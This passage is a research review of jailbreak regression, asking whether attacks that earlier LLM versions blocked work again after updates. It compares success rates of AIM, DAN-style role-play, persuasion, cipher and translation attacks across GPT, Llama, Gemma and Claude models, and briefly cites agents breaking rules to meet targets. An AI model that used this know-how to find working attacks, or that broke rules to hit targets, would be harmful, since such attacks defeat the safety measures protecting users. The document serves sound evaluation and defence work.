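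FAR.AI avoids this problem by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs from $58 to more than $14,000. The highest figure is for the two strongest models, in which the researchers found no universal jailbreak. Removing attacks that no longer work could lower these estimates, because the search would cost less even though the model would be no easier to break. FAR.AI also cautions that its result for those two models covers only the attacks it tested.

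An evaluator can account for repeated attempts with hit@k, which garak's *Reporting* describes as the share of prompts that succeed at least once in *k* tries. Garak averages this measure across prompts, so including many prompts that no longer work would still lower the score.

Separate results show both problems best, because a reader can ignore the zeros without losing track of them. They are even more useful if the evaluator tries several versions of each attack. Maple and colleagues point out in their study of attack settings that developers who see only the most successful version may fix that one and leave others working. They recommend also reporting how typical the best version is and how many additional harmful requests the other versions unlock.

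A full list of results for the trimmed suite would give success rates for three attacks and mark the other seven "not run". Readers still wouldn't know that one of the seven had started working again, but they could see that nobody had tested it.

Publishing separate results is harder for a private benchmark. MLCommons publishes the success rate of each attack category only as an average across all eight models. It withholds each model's results by category because it can't yet provide adequate margins of error and is concerned that the details would help attackers. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether a category had become less effective on every model or had become effective again on one and less effective on the rest.

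## Whether blocked attacks return in later models

Evaluators could safely retire a blocked attack if every later model also blocked it. Several studies show that old attacks become less effective, on average, as companies release new models. There is also reasonable evidence, though from only a few model families, that a new version can be less robust overall than the one it replaces. There is least evidence on whether a particular attack can stop working and later work again, which is what maintainers most need to know before retiring it.

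### What would count as a return

A resurgence occurs when an attack that an earlier version blocked works again. To demonstrate one fully, a tester needs results from at least three versions: one on which the attack works, a later one that blocks it, and a still later one on which it works again. Two versions are enough to show a regression, in which the newer version has lost a defence the older one had.

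The tester also has to use the same requests and the same judge each time. Otherwise, the same attack on the same model can give different results, as it did in two studies of GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tried AIM, the role-play prompt with the most votes on Albert's Jailbreak Chat website. With AIM attached, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 31 of 100 sensitive questions. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested AIM on the same version and reported a success rate of 62%.

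Differences in the questions and the judge could easily explain why the attack seems to have become twice as effective. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 5% of the questions in the first study and 38% of those in the second. Chen and his co-authors labelled the responses by hand, while Chu's team used GPT-4 as the judge. OpenAI may have made minor updates to the model without changing the version's name, but the tests differed far more than the model did.

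Random variation can also make a blocked attack seem to return. Chen's team checked for random variation in a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, where 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June 2023. They ran each version twice. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so randomness could explain only a small part of the change. Jailbreak testers could likewise run an old attack twice on each version.

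The success of a new prompt from an old family doesn't show that a blocked prompt has started working again. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports that the newest DAN prompt succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older versions had lower success rates because OpenAI had begun to block them.

An old jailbreak that works on another company's new model also doesn't count as a resurgence, since that company may never have blocked it. The same applies to separate models from one company, such as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1, which Fang and colleagues found vulnerable to different attacks.

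### The decline of old attacks

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence that jailbreaks have become less successful. It tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. The small model trained to judge the responses agreed with human labels on 95% of a difficult set of 330.

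Some of the low rates have other explanations. Huang's team found that small models sometimes resist a complicated attack because they can't follow it and give a confused or irrelevant answer. Several methods that rewrite or break up the request also did much worse than in their original papers. The altered request may no longer ask for the same thing, so a model can answer it without giving the attacker anything useful. An earlier judge might have counted that answer as a success, so a change in the definition of success can explain part of the drop from a published rate to a newly measured one.

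Fang's team avoided that problem by using one judge for every model. All 30 of their attacks succeeded at least half of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while half of them never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. But Mousetrap's success rate fell only from 100% to 82%, so a large drop in the average doesn't mean that every attack has become much weaker.

Two older studies followed models through updates. Chen's team compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same 100 questions.

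| Model | Plain questions answered, March → June | Questions answered with AIM, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% → 5% | 78% → 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% → 8% | 100% → 96% |

AIM became much less effective against GPT-4 over three months, but its effectiveness against GPT-3.5 hardly changed. GPT-3.5 answered six more plain questions than before, which could be a small regression but might be chance.

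Chu's team repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. In February 2024, OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from its June 2023 version to one from January 2024, and all but one of the attacks became less effective. The update largely stopped handwritten prompts such as AIM and most attacks that disguise the wording. Methods that search for a working prompt held up better. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and its results barely changed.

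After the February switch, the success rates on GPT-3.5 kept rising and falling slightly. Chu's team suspected that OpenAI was still adjusting the model. The small rises are weak evidence that blocked attacks were returning, because randomness in the replies or inconsistent judging could also cause them.

Huang's team later tested this study's judging method on their 330 difficult responses. It caught 98.6% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 23.6% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Chu's team had found 94.8% agreement with human labels on 640 randomly chosen responses. Both results can be right, since Huang's set left out obvious refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge, and Huang's team ran the method with a smaller model. The earlier study's absolute success rates may be too high, but a sudden drop across many attacks with the judge unchanged is still good evidence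 that the update helped.

The study also has results for three successive Llama models, and they don't all point the same way.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all attacks | 36% | 29% | 26% |
| AIM | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Several disguises combined | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Plain requests | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The average fell, and AIM stopped working, but translation and combined disguises became about three times as effective. Chu's team thinks such attacks succeed on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because those models are better at understanding unusual text. The newer Llama models may have become more vulnerable for the same reason, though the study doesn't test this. These attacks had never worked well on Llama, so the increase isn't a case of blocked attacks returning. Even on Llama 3.1, they were less effective than asking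 plainly. Still, an evaluator who dropped them after seeing the Llama 2 results would have missed a steady rise in their effectiveness.

Old attacks often have a success rate of zero on the newest models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reported no successes for four comparison attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although for two of the attacks, OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model.

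### A reversal in the Gemma models

Robustness can fall from one model generation to the next even when it generally rises. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests and combined them with attack strategies and disguises. It kept the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm, up to 288 attacks. Mitra ran the search three times on each model from different random starting points.

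| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | ASR of the attacks kept (mean ± standard deviation) | ASR of the 400 original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than the models before and after it. Its lowest result in three runs was 32.9%, above the highest for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%). But three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance at the conventional level. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest results in one group, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. The first version of Mitra's paper reported *p*-values of about 0.03, which the second version withdraws, attributing them to a software error.

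The last column supports the main result. All four models received the same 400 requests, with no search that might have worked better on one model than another. Gemma 2 gave harmful answers to about 21 of them and Gemma 3 to about 45, so at least 24 requests must have gone from a safe response to a harmful one. But these were plain requests, and Mitra ran them only once on each model.

The study's judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is a weakness. When Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter model check 46 responses that the judge had classified as harmful, the larger model agreed on 34. The first version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. This produced much higher success rates for the four generations (59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9%), but their ranking was the same.

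The change of definition mattered much more when Mitra replayed the attacks from one generation on the others. Under the first definition, attacks found on other generations seemed to work 44–46% of the time on Gemma 3. Once the response also had to be harmful, that fell to 4.5–6.7%. Under this stricter definition, replayed attacks succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time across all pairs of generations.

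Most of the attacks hadn't worked on the original model either, so those low rates don't necessarily mean that old attacks seldom work on other versions. Only 19.0% of the attacks found on Gemma 2 had succeeded there. A replay rate of 6.7% on Gemma 3 could therefore mean that as many as a third of the successful ones still worked.

Each rate is also an average for a pair of generations, so it doesn't track individual attacks. A resurgence would be an attack from the Gemma 1 collection that succeeded on Gemma 1, failed on Gemma 2 and succeeded again on Gemma 3. Mitra recorded the result of every replay, so a researcher with those records could count such cases. The success rate for cybercrime requests falls from 70.4% on Gemma 1 to 47.2% on Gemma 2, then rises to 83.3% on Gemma 3 before dropping to 1.9% on Gemma 4. But the three Gemma 2 runs ranged from 11.1% to 80.6%, so the first fall may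 be noise.

Researchers have found similar reversals in other kinds of safety test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents performance targets that were easier to meet by breaking rules. Newer models broke the rules more often than their predecessors in four model families and less often in five. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, studied the security of code from 32 models. Newer models wrote more secure code overall, but the newest proprietary models made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Neither study tested jailbreaks, but both suggest that an update can improve a model's average result while undoing some earlier progress.

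### Known jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides stronger evidence that blocked jailbreaks can work again. It describes safety tests of GPT-5.2's fast "Instant" version and slower "Thinking" version. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests for prohibited content, using examples adapted from StrongREJECT. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, calculated from the share of safe responses that OpenAI reports.

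| Model | Unsafe responses to known jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025) | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant blocked most of the attacks that worked on its predecessor, but GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of that improvement. The Thinking version became slightly safer in the same release, so a company that tested only one of the two could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

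OpenAI doesn't list the results for individual prompts, but the totals set a minimum for the number of negative flips, meaning test items that the old version passes and the new version fails:

share of negative flips ≥ new failure rate − old failure rate

GPT-5.2 Instant failed at least 9.8% of the test (12.2% − 2.4%) on items that GPT-5.1 Instant had passed. The share could be as high as 12.2%, if GPT-5.2 Instant passed every item that GPT-5.1 Instant had failed.

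This minimum assumes that the automated grader was right. OpenAI investigated the failures and attributed some to the grader. It described the rest as an apparent regression in some cases involving "illicit" requests, but didn't say how many there were. In a separate test with difficult conversations from real use, the Instant model's unsafe rate on illicit requests also rose, from 14.7% to 17.3%. This offers some support for a regression, though the change was much smaller.

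The three Instant results don't establish that any one prompt worked, stopped working and then worked again, even though they look like a resurgence. The 15.0% of items that GPT-5 Instant failed could be entirely different from the 12.2% that GPT-5.2 Instant failed. Some overlap is likely because the test uses the same jailbreaks each time, but only the individual results could confirm it.

OpenAI had also removed the StrongREJECT examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the test was "highly saturated". Removing them made the decline easier to see. But if OpenAI chose them before it tested GPT-5.2, the score can't show whether the new model failed on any of them. If it used GPT-5.2's results to choose them, the new model was consistently safe on them too, but the next model could fail on them without the score showing it.

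### Item-by-item results

*JevBreak* (2026) gives the clearest count of attacks that changed from failure to success. The attacks add text to an input so that a model gives the wrong answer. They aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, because they don't try to obtain harmful content. The study compared two versions of a model called JEV on 981 test cases that both versions answered correctly without an attack.

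| Result under attack | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both versions failed | 251 |
| Only the older version failed | 107 |
| Only the newer version failed | 57 |
| Neither version failed | 566 |

The newer version failed in 308 cases, down from 358, so it was more robust overall. But it also failed in 57 (9.1%) of the 623 cases where the older version had resisted the attack, which the two totals alone would not show.

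A standard statistical test for paired results, called McNemar's test, uses just the cases on which the versions disagree:

χ² = (107 − 57)² ÷ (107 + 57) = 15.2

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if results were equally likely to change in either direction, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance. The test doesn't show that each of the 57 new failures was a lasting change, because some cases might pass on one run and fail on another. A failure in the same test case also doesn't necessarily involve the same attack text. The study recommends repeating attack evaluations after every upgrade, which seems reasonable even if many of the 57 are noise.

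Ordinary ability tests show the same kind of turnover. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on US medical exam questions fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed as the update corrected some mistakes and added others.

### Persuasion attacks on three Claude models

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the most informative study of this question on recent commercial models. It reports the largest rise in the success rate of a nearly blocked technique, but it leaves out the test that would have shown whether older attacks had returned. Franco ran tree search and a persuasion attack on all three Anthropic models, with the same harmful requests and the same panel of judges. Unlike tree search, the persuasion attack rewords each request only once, for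 instance by appealing to authority, and doesn't use the model's replies.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Persuasion succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on its direct successor, Fable 5.1. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it does not depend on how strict the judging was. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models whether an attack needed one judge's vote to count as a success, all five votes, or any number in between. The combined success rate on Fable 5.1 was 2.2 times the rate on Fable 5 when one vote was enough, and 5.0 times when the vote had to be unanimous.

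Part of the decline in robustness came from Fable 5.1 returning fewer empty responses, which can't be harmful. Fable 5 returned them for 44% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 for 24%. Among the attempts that received a reply, the success rate of tree search rose only slightly from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, from 9.7% to 12.1%. The success rate of persuasion rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, so more frequent replies can't fully explain why Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to it.

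The results by type of harm come closest to showing a resurgence. In three of the ten categories, persuasion worked on Opus 4.8, never worked on Fable 5 and worked again on Fable 5.1.

| Type of request | Approximate number of requests | Successes on Opus 4.8 | Successes on Fable 5 | Successes on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 725 | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Privacy | 500 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Intellectual property | 300 | 3 | 0 | 16 |

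For intellectual property, about 300 failures in a row would normally imply a success rate of at most 1%. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the attack no longer worked on those requests, but it succeeded 5.3% of the time on the next model. Selecting categories with no successes makes a later increase more likely, since their rates can only stay the same or rise. But this selection can't fully explain the increase, because persuasion became more effective in all ten categories.

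Opus 4.8 also comes from a different line of Anthropic's models, so the table doesn't follow one model through three versions. A language model wrote the persuasive prompts separately for each round of tests, so the table shows that a technique returned. It is unknown whether any particular prompt that failed on Fable 5 would work on Fable 5.1.

Robustness to tree search improved on child-safety requests, where the attack's success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have improved the area where Fable 5 was weakest against tree search, while the model became more vulnerable to persuasion in other areas.

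### The changed attacker

Franco wrote the first round of attacks with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B modified not to refuse harmful requests, and the second round, on Fable 5.1, with a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model could write more persuasive prompts, which may explain some of the increase.

Franco gives three reasons to think a stronger attacker can't explain all the changes. It should help all the methods about equally, but persuasion improved far more than tree search. It also shouldn't have made child-safety attacks less successful. And the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

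The first argument is weaker than it looks. Franco describes the increase as 16-fold for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among attempts that received a reply. The study's own results show an 18-fold increase for persuasion, or about 14-fold among attempts with a reply, and an increase of about a quarter for tree search. The contrast is still large, but a better writer might not help both methods equally, because tree search can recover from a poor first prompt by trying others, while the persuasion attack has only one chance. Tree search also used a different model to guide its choices in the second round, which could have helped or hindered it.

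The drop in child-safety failures is better evidence that the models themselves differ, although it too comes from tree search. Franco concludes that the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the increase came from the attacker, but Franco has not done this.

### The missing static test

The static attacks would have avoided this problem, because they need no second model to write them. Franco could have sent Fable 5.1 the same 46,956 prompts as Fable 5 and compared the results one by one, which would have directly tested whether previously blocked prompts worked again.

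Franco doesn't explain why the static attacks are missing. Cost is a plausible reason. Franco ran out of credit while trying another method, PAIR, on Fable 5.1, and the static group involved six times as many attempts as persuasion. The very low rates on the earlier models may also have made the static attacks seem unnecessary.

Without the test, the published results are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. If the rate had stayed at 0.04%, Fable 5.1 would have failed about 17 times. If static attacks had become 18 times as effective, as persuasion did, it would have failed roughly 300 times, a rate of about 0.65%.

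The low rates on both earlier models are a good reason to expect a low rate on Fable 5.1, but the same reasoning would have failed for persuasion. The static group also mixes different kinds of attack. Some encode or split up the text, while others use DAN-style role-play or present the request as an encyclopedia article. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to requests with a plausible framing, so the role-play and encyclopedia prompts may be more likely to work again than the encodings. Even if Franco had run the test, a combined rate might not have shown that difference.

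Franco helpfully marks the missing results as not run, which makes the gap easy to find. Franco is less careful in concluding that obfuscation alone is "no longer a viable attack against frontier models", because the evidence comes from two models from one company, and neither is the newest in the study. Franco also warns operators not to carry over a safety assessment from one version to the next, and by that standard the static result for Fable 5 can't replace a test of Fable 5.1.

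## Why a blocked attack can work again

A fix for a jailbreak is often less durable than a patch in ordinary software. Programmers usually build each version of a program on the code of the last one, so a patch stays in place until someone changes it. To block a jailbreak, the developer may train the model to refuse, add a filter around it, or write a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), and any of these fixes can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

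### Where a fix can sit

| Place | How it stops an attack | How a later product can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model learns to refuse | The developer trains a new model, or someone fine-tunes or compresses the old one |
| Input or output filter | A separate program blocks the prompt or withholds the reply | Another model or interface runs without the filter |
| System prompt | Standing instructions tell the model what to refuse | The developer or a business customer rewrites them |

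Filters are the defense most like a code patch, because a company can move them unchanged from one model to the next. But it may not use them on every product. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. Three had the company's filters against dangerous biology requests, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 did not. An attack that only the filters had stopped could still work on those two.

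System prompts are easy to change, and small changes can greatly affect how a model behaves. *History Anchors* (2026) put AI agents in 100 scenarios in which earlier steps had already been harmful. With a neutral system prompt, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose another unsafe action. With one sentence added to the prompt, the same models chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. A business that edits its system prompt could weaken a defence against jailbreaks just as easily, although the study didn't involve jailbreaks by users.

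Fixes made through training are the hardest to keep track of, because the weights that produce a refusal also affect other behavior. The experiments below show several ways to weaken a refusal, but many use plain harmful requests, and none follows one jailbreak from working to blocked and back to working. One of these causes may explain a particular case, such as the success of persuasion on Fable 5.1 or the reversal that Mitra found in the Gemma models, but this is still a hypothesis.

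### A new training run

Developers train a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches that model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A company that replaces the base model has to repeat the refusal training on the new one.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether repeating a model's training would produce the same weaknesses. They used small base models, with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text. The three base models for each collection differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, again changing only the seed, which made 150 models. Then they collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212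 jailbreak prompts.

| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The same training text, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |

Using different training text as well lowered the correlation only slightly more, to 0.779. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended more on chance events in pretraining than on the choice of text. Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its weaknesses. Models from the repeated runs had a correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for models with the same base.

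A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so the models had many weaknesses in common. The judge also missed many refusals, and after checking its labels, Chang and colleagues lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. But human labels for four of the models also showed that models with the same base were more alike.

These were related models rather than successive versions, and nobody had trained one to block an attack that worked on another. A real developer could add its record of old attacks to the new model's safety training. But the results suggest that repeating the old safety training on a new base model doesn't guarantee the same defences. Old attacks are therefore especially worth rerunning when a company changes the base model, although outsiders often won't know that it has.

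### New training data and objectives

A developer can also weaken refusals by training an existing model for a new purpose. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared chat models with versions that had received further training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%.

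The models came from several families, and one had received only about 1,000 reasoning examples. In many of the failures, the model's written reasoning included an innocent motive that the user had never mentioned. The researchers used a harm threshold of 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 is completely safe, so some of the harmful answers may have been mild. They also found that including 50 safety examples in one model's reasoning training raised its refusal rate above 95%.

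Developers may also want a model to refuse less often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than earlier versions. This could be an improvement if the earlier versions refused reasonable requests. It could also revive old jailbreaks that present a harmful request as a reasonable one, but this is untested.

### Later fine-tuning

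Businesses often fine-tune a model on their own data before they use it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of how this affects refusals, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

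The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven of the models three times on each of five datasets, training only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 runs. Medical exam questions never did, and school mathematics problems did so only in the three runs on OLMo-2-13B.

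Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on instructions, it answered 34% to 59%, but the rate stayed below 2% after training on mathematics or medicine. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same mathematics problems. The difference may come from the training settings or the safety tests. Either way, a business can't assume that a dataset is safe to train on because it did little damage to safety in someone else's experiment.

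Cao and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

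The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests but used that information less when they began to answer. This is only a likely explanation, because the probes measure what information is present, not what causes a refusal. Other studies found a similar pattern. Yong and Bach's reasoning models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe when asked, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models kept detecting harm while refusing less. If jailbreak defences work the same way, a model could lose one without forgetting what it had learned about harmful content.

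A retest in only one language may miss the damage. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, but there was no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

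Three native Korean speakers, who didn't know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, confirmed the increase but put it at only 40% to 75% of the judge's figure. The judge had also begun to flag more answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably reacting partly to the model's new style. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would have overstated the decline in safety.

### Compressed copies

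People who run models on laptops and phones usually use compressed copies, in which each weight is rounded to save memory. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with copies that store most weights in 4 bits, about a quarter of the original size. In one test, 400 jailbreak prompts succeeded 45.0% of the time on the original Llama-3.2-3B and 34.8% on the compressed copy. The copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often than the original did, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

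A different test forced models to begin with the first few words of a compliant answer. In that test, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers instead rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the automatic judge, and by more according to human labels. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the original weights by the same amount as compression does, but in random patterns, which had almost no effect on average. When Kaya reversed the actual rounding errors, the estimated effects on both models also reversed, though neither reversed result was statistically significant by itself. The effect seems to depend on how the compression method rounds the weights. One popular 4-bit format caused no significant change in either model, so a test of one compressed copy is weak evidence about another.

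### Images and sound

A text model's defences may not cover types of input that a developer adds later. In *MMAligner* (2026), four open models refused unsafe requests 31.61% less often on average when the input included an image. The models usually still engaged with the harmful purpose, so failure to understand the image doesn't explain most of the drop.

One possible reason is that the refusals a model learned from text carry over poorly to images. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), models that represented images and text more differently were also less safe, and reducing this difference during training improved safety by up to 16.3% on some tests.

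These results show that a defence can be bypassed even though it may still work against the original attack. A model might still refuse an old jailbreak sent as text but answer the same request when part of it is sent as an image. An evaluator who reran only the original text would correctly record a refusal, but that result wouldn't apply to the whole product.

### More capable models

Some old attacks failed only because the model couldn't understand them, as Huang and colleagues found with complicated attacks on small models. The developer never fixed the weakness those attacks target, so a more capable model may be vulnerable to them.

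Zhu and colleagues measured how much such disguises reduced Claude models' accuracy by applying 28 jailbreaks, 19 based on ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that the researchers allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. In a sample of answers they read, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

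The questions had correct answers and stood in for harmful scientific work. The experiment therefore shows that stronger models can understand more attacks, but not that they will comply with a harmful request once they understand it. A model that can decode a disguised request may also be better at recognising that the request is harmful.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that more hopeful possibility in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had language models write jailbreaks against one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Success rates dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general knowledge test. Greater capability may therefore make a model more vulnerable to old cipher attacks but harder for a weaker attacker to persuade.

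Attackers improve too. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more successful jailbreaks, so a stronger attacker may explain part of the rise in persuasion on Fable 5.1. The researchers also found that four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would predict, while later Llama models were not. They attribute the early models' resistance to heavy safety training, which suggests that a company can lose this advantage if it later changes its approach.

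### Counting what an update breaks

An overall improvement can hide lost defences, as the 57 new failures in *JevBreak* showed. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts to two versions of a model, and the old version fails on 100 and the new one on 80. The new version may still fail on some prompts that the old one blocked.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
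| Old version passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

In this example, the update repaired 60 failures and caused 40 new ones. Those 40 are negative flips, and their rate is:

negative flip rate = new failures on prompts that the old version passed ÷ all prompts that the old version passed

This gives 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the prompts instead, which would give 4.0%, so a report should state which denominator it uses. From the totals alone, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 8.9%, because the update could have repaired 20 failures and caused none, or repaired all 100 and caused 80.

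In Kaya's results, compression made Llama-3.2-3B more resistant overall, with 54 of the 400 jailbreaks succeeding only on the original. But 13 succeeded only on the compressed copy. The original had resisted 220 jailbreaks, so the negative flip rate was 13 out of 220, or 5.9%.

Some flips would happen even without an update. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how varied the replies are). The judge's verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. If running the old version twice also turned about 40 passes into failures, the 40 negative flips in the example would not be evidence that the update weakened anything.

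How an evaluator chooses attacks also affects what a flip means. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports negative flips in image classifiers that were more robust on average than their predecessors. The researchers searched for a new attack on each version, so a flip could mean that the new model had a different weakness, not that an old attack had started working.

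Angioni and colleagues reduced flips by penalising the new model during training when it departed from the old model's behaviour on attacks the old model had resisted. A language model developer could try something similar with old jailbreaks, but only if it had kept them.

### Predicting which attacks will return

Evaluators could save money if they knew in advance which refusals an update would undo. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of similar regressions in ordinary tasks. They studied five updates within families of open-weight models, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding.

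Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but between 2.6% and 55.2% of previously correct answers became wrong. For example, an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on one multiple-choice benchmark by 2.1 percentage points but turned 365 of 1,245 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses.

Sheng and Lu tested whether they could predict these flips from a model's confidence, from changes in the probabilities it gave to words or answers, or from changes in its internal activity. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in probability helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single signal.

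These findings would apply to jailbreaks only if refusals behaved like correct answers. The judge would need to score refusals reliably, and the model's confidence in refusing would need to reflect how likely the refusal was to survive an update. The evaluator would also need to see the model's probabilities or internal activity, which many commercial models don't provide. None of these signals would reveal a missing filter or a rewritten system prompt.

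Most of the signals also require running the new model on the prompt. For a fixed jailbreak, the evaluator would then already have the reply and would save only the work of judging it. The old model's confidence is available before the new model is run, but it predicted flips inconsistently. Sheng and Lu measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than an answer that stayed correct; chance would give 50%. The figure was 74% to 84% on the larger multiple-choice benchmark, but only 44% to 64% on one coding benchmark.

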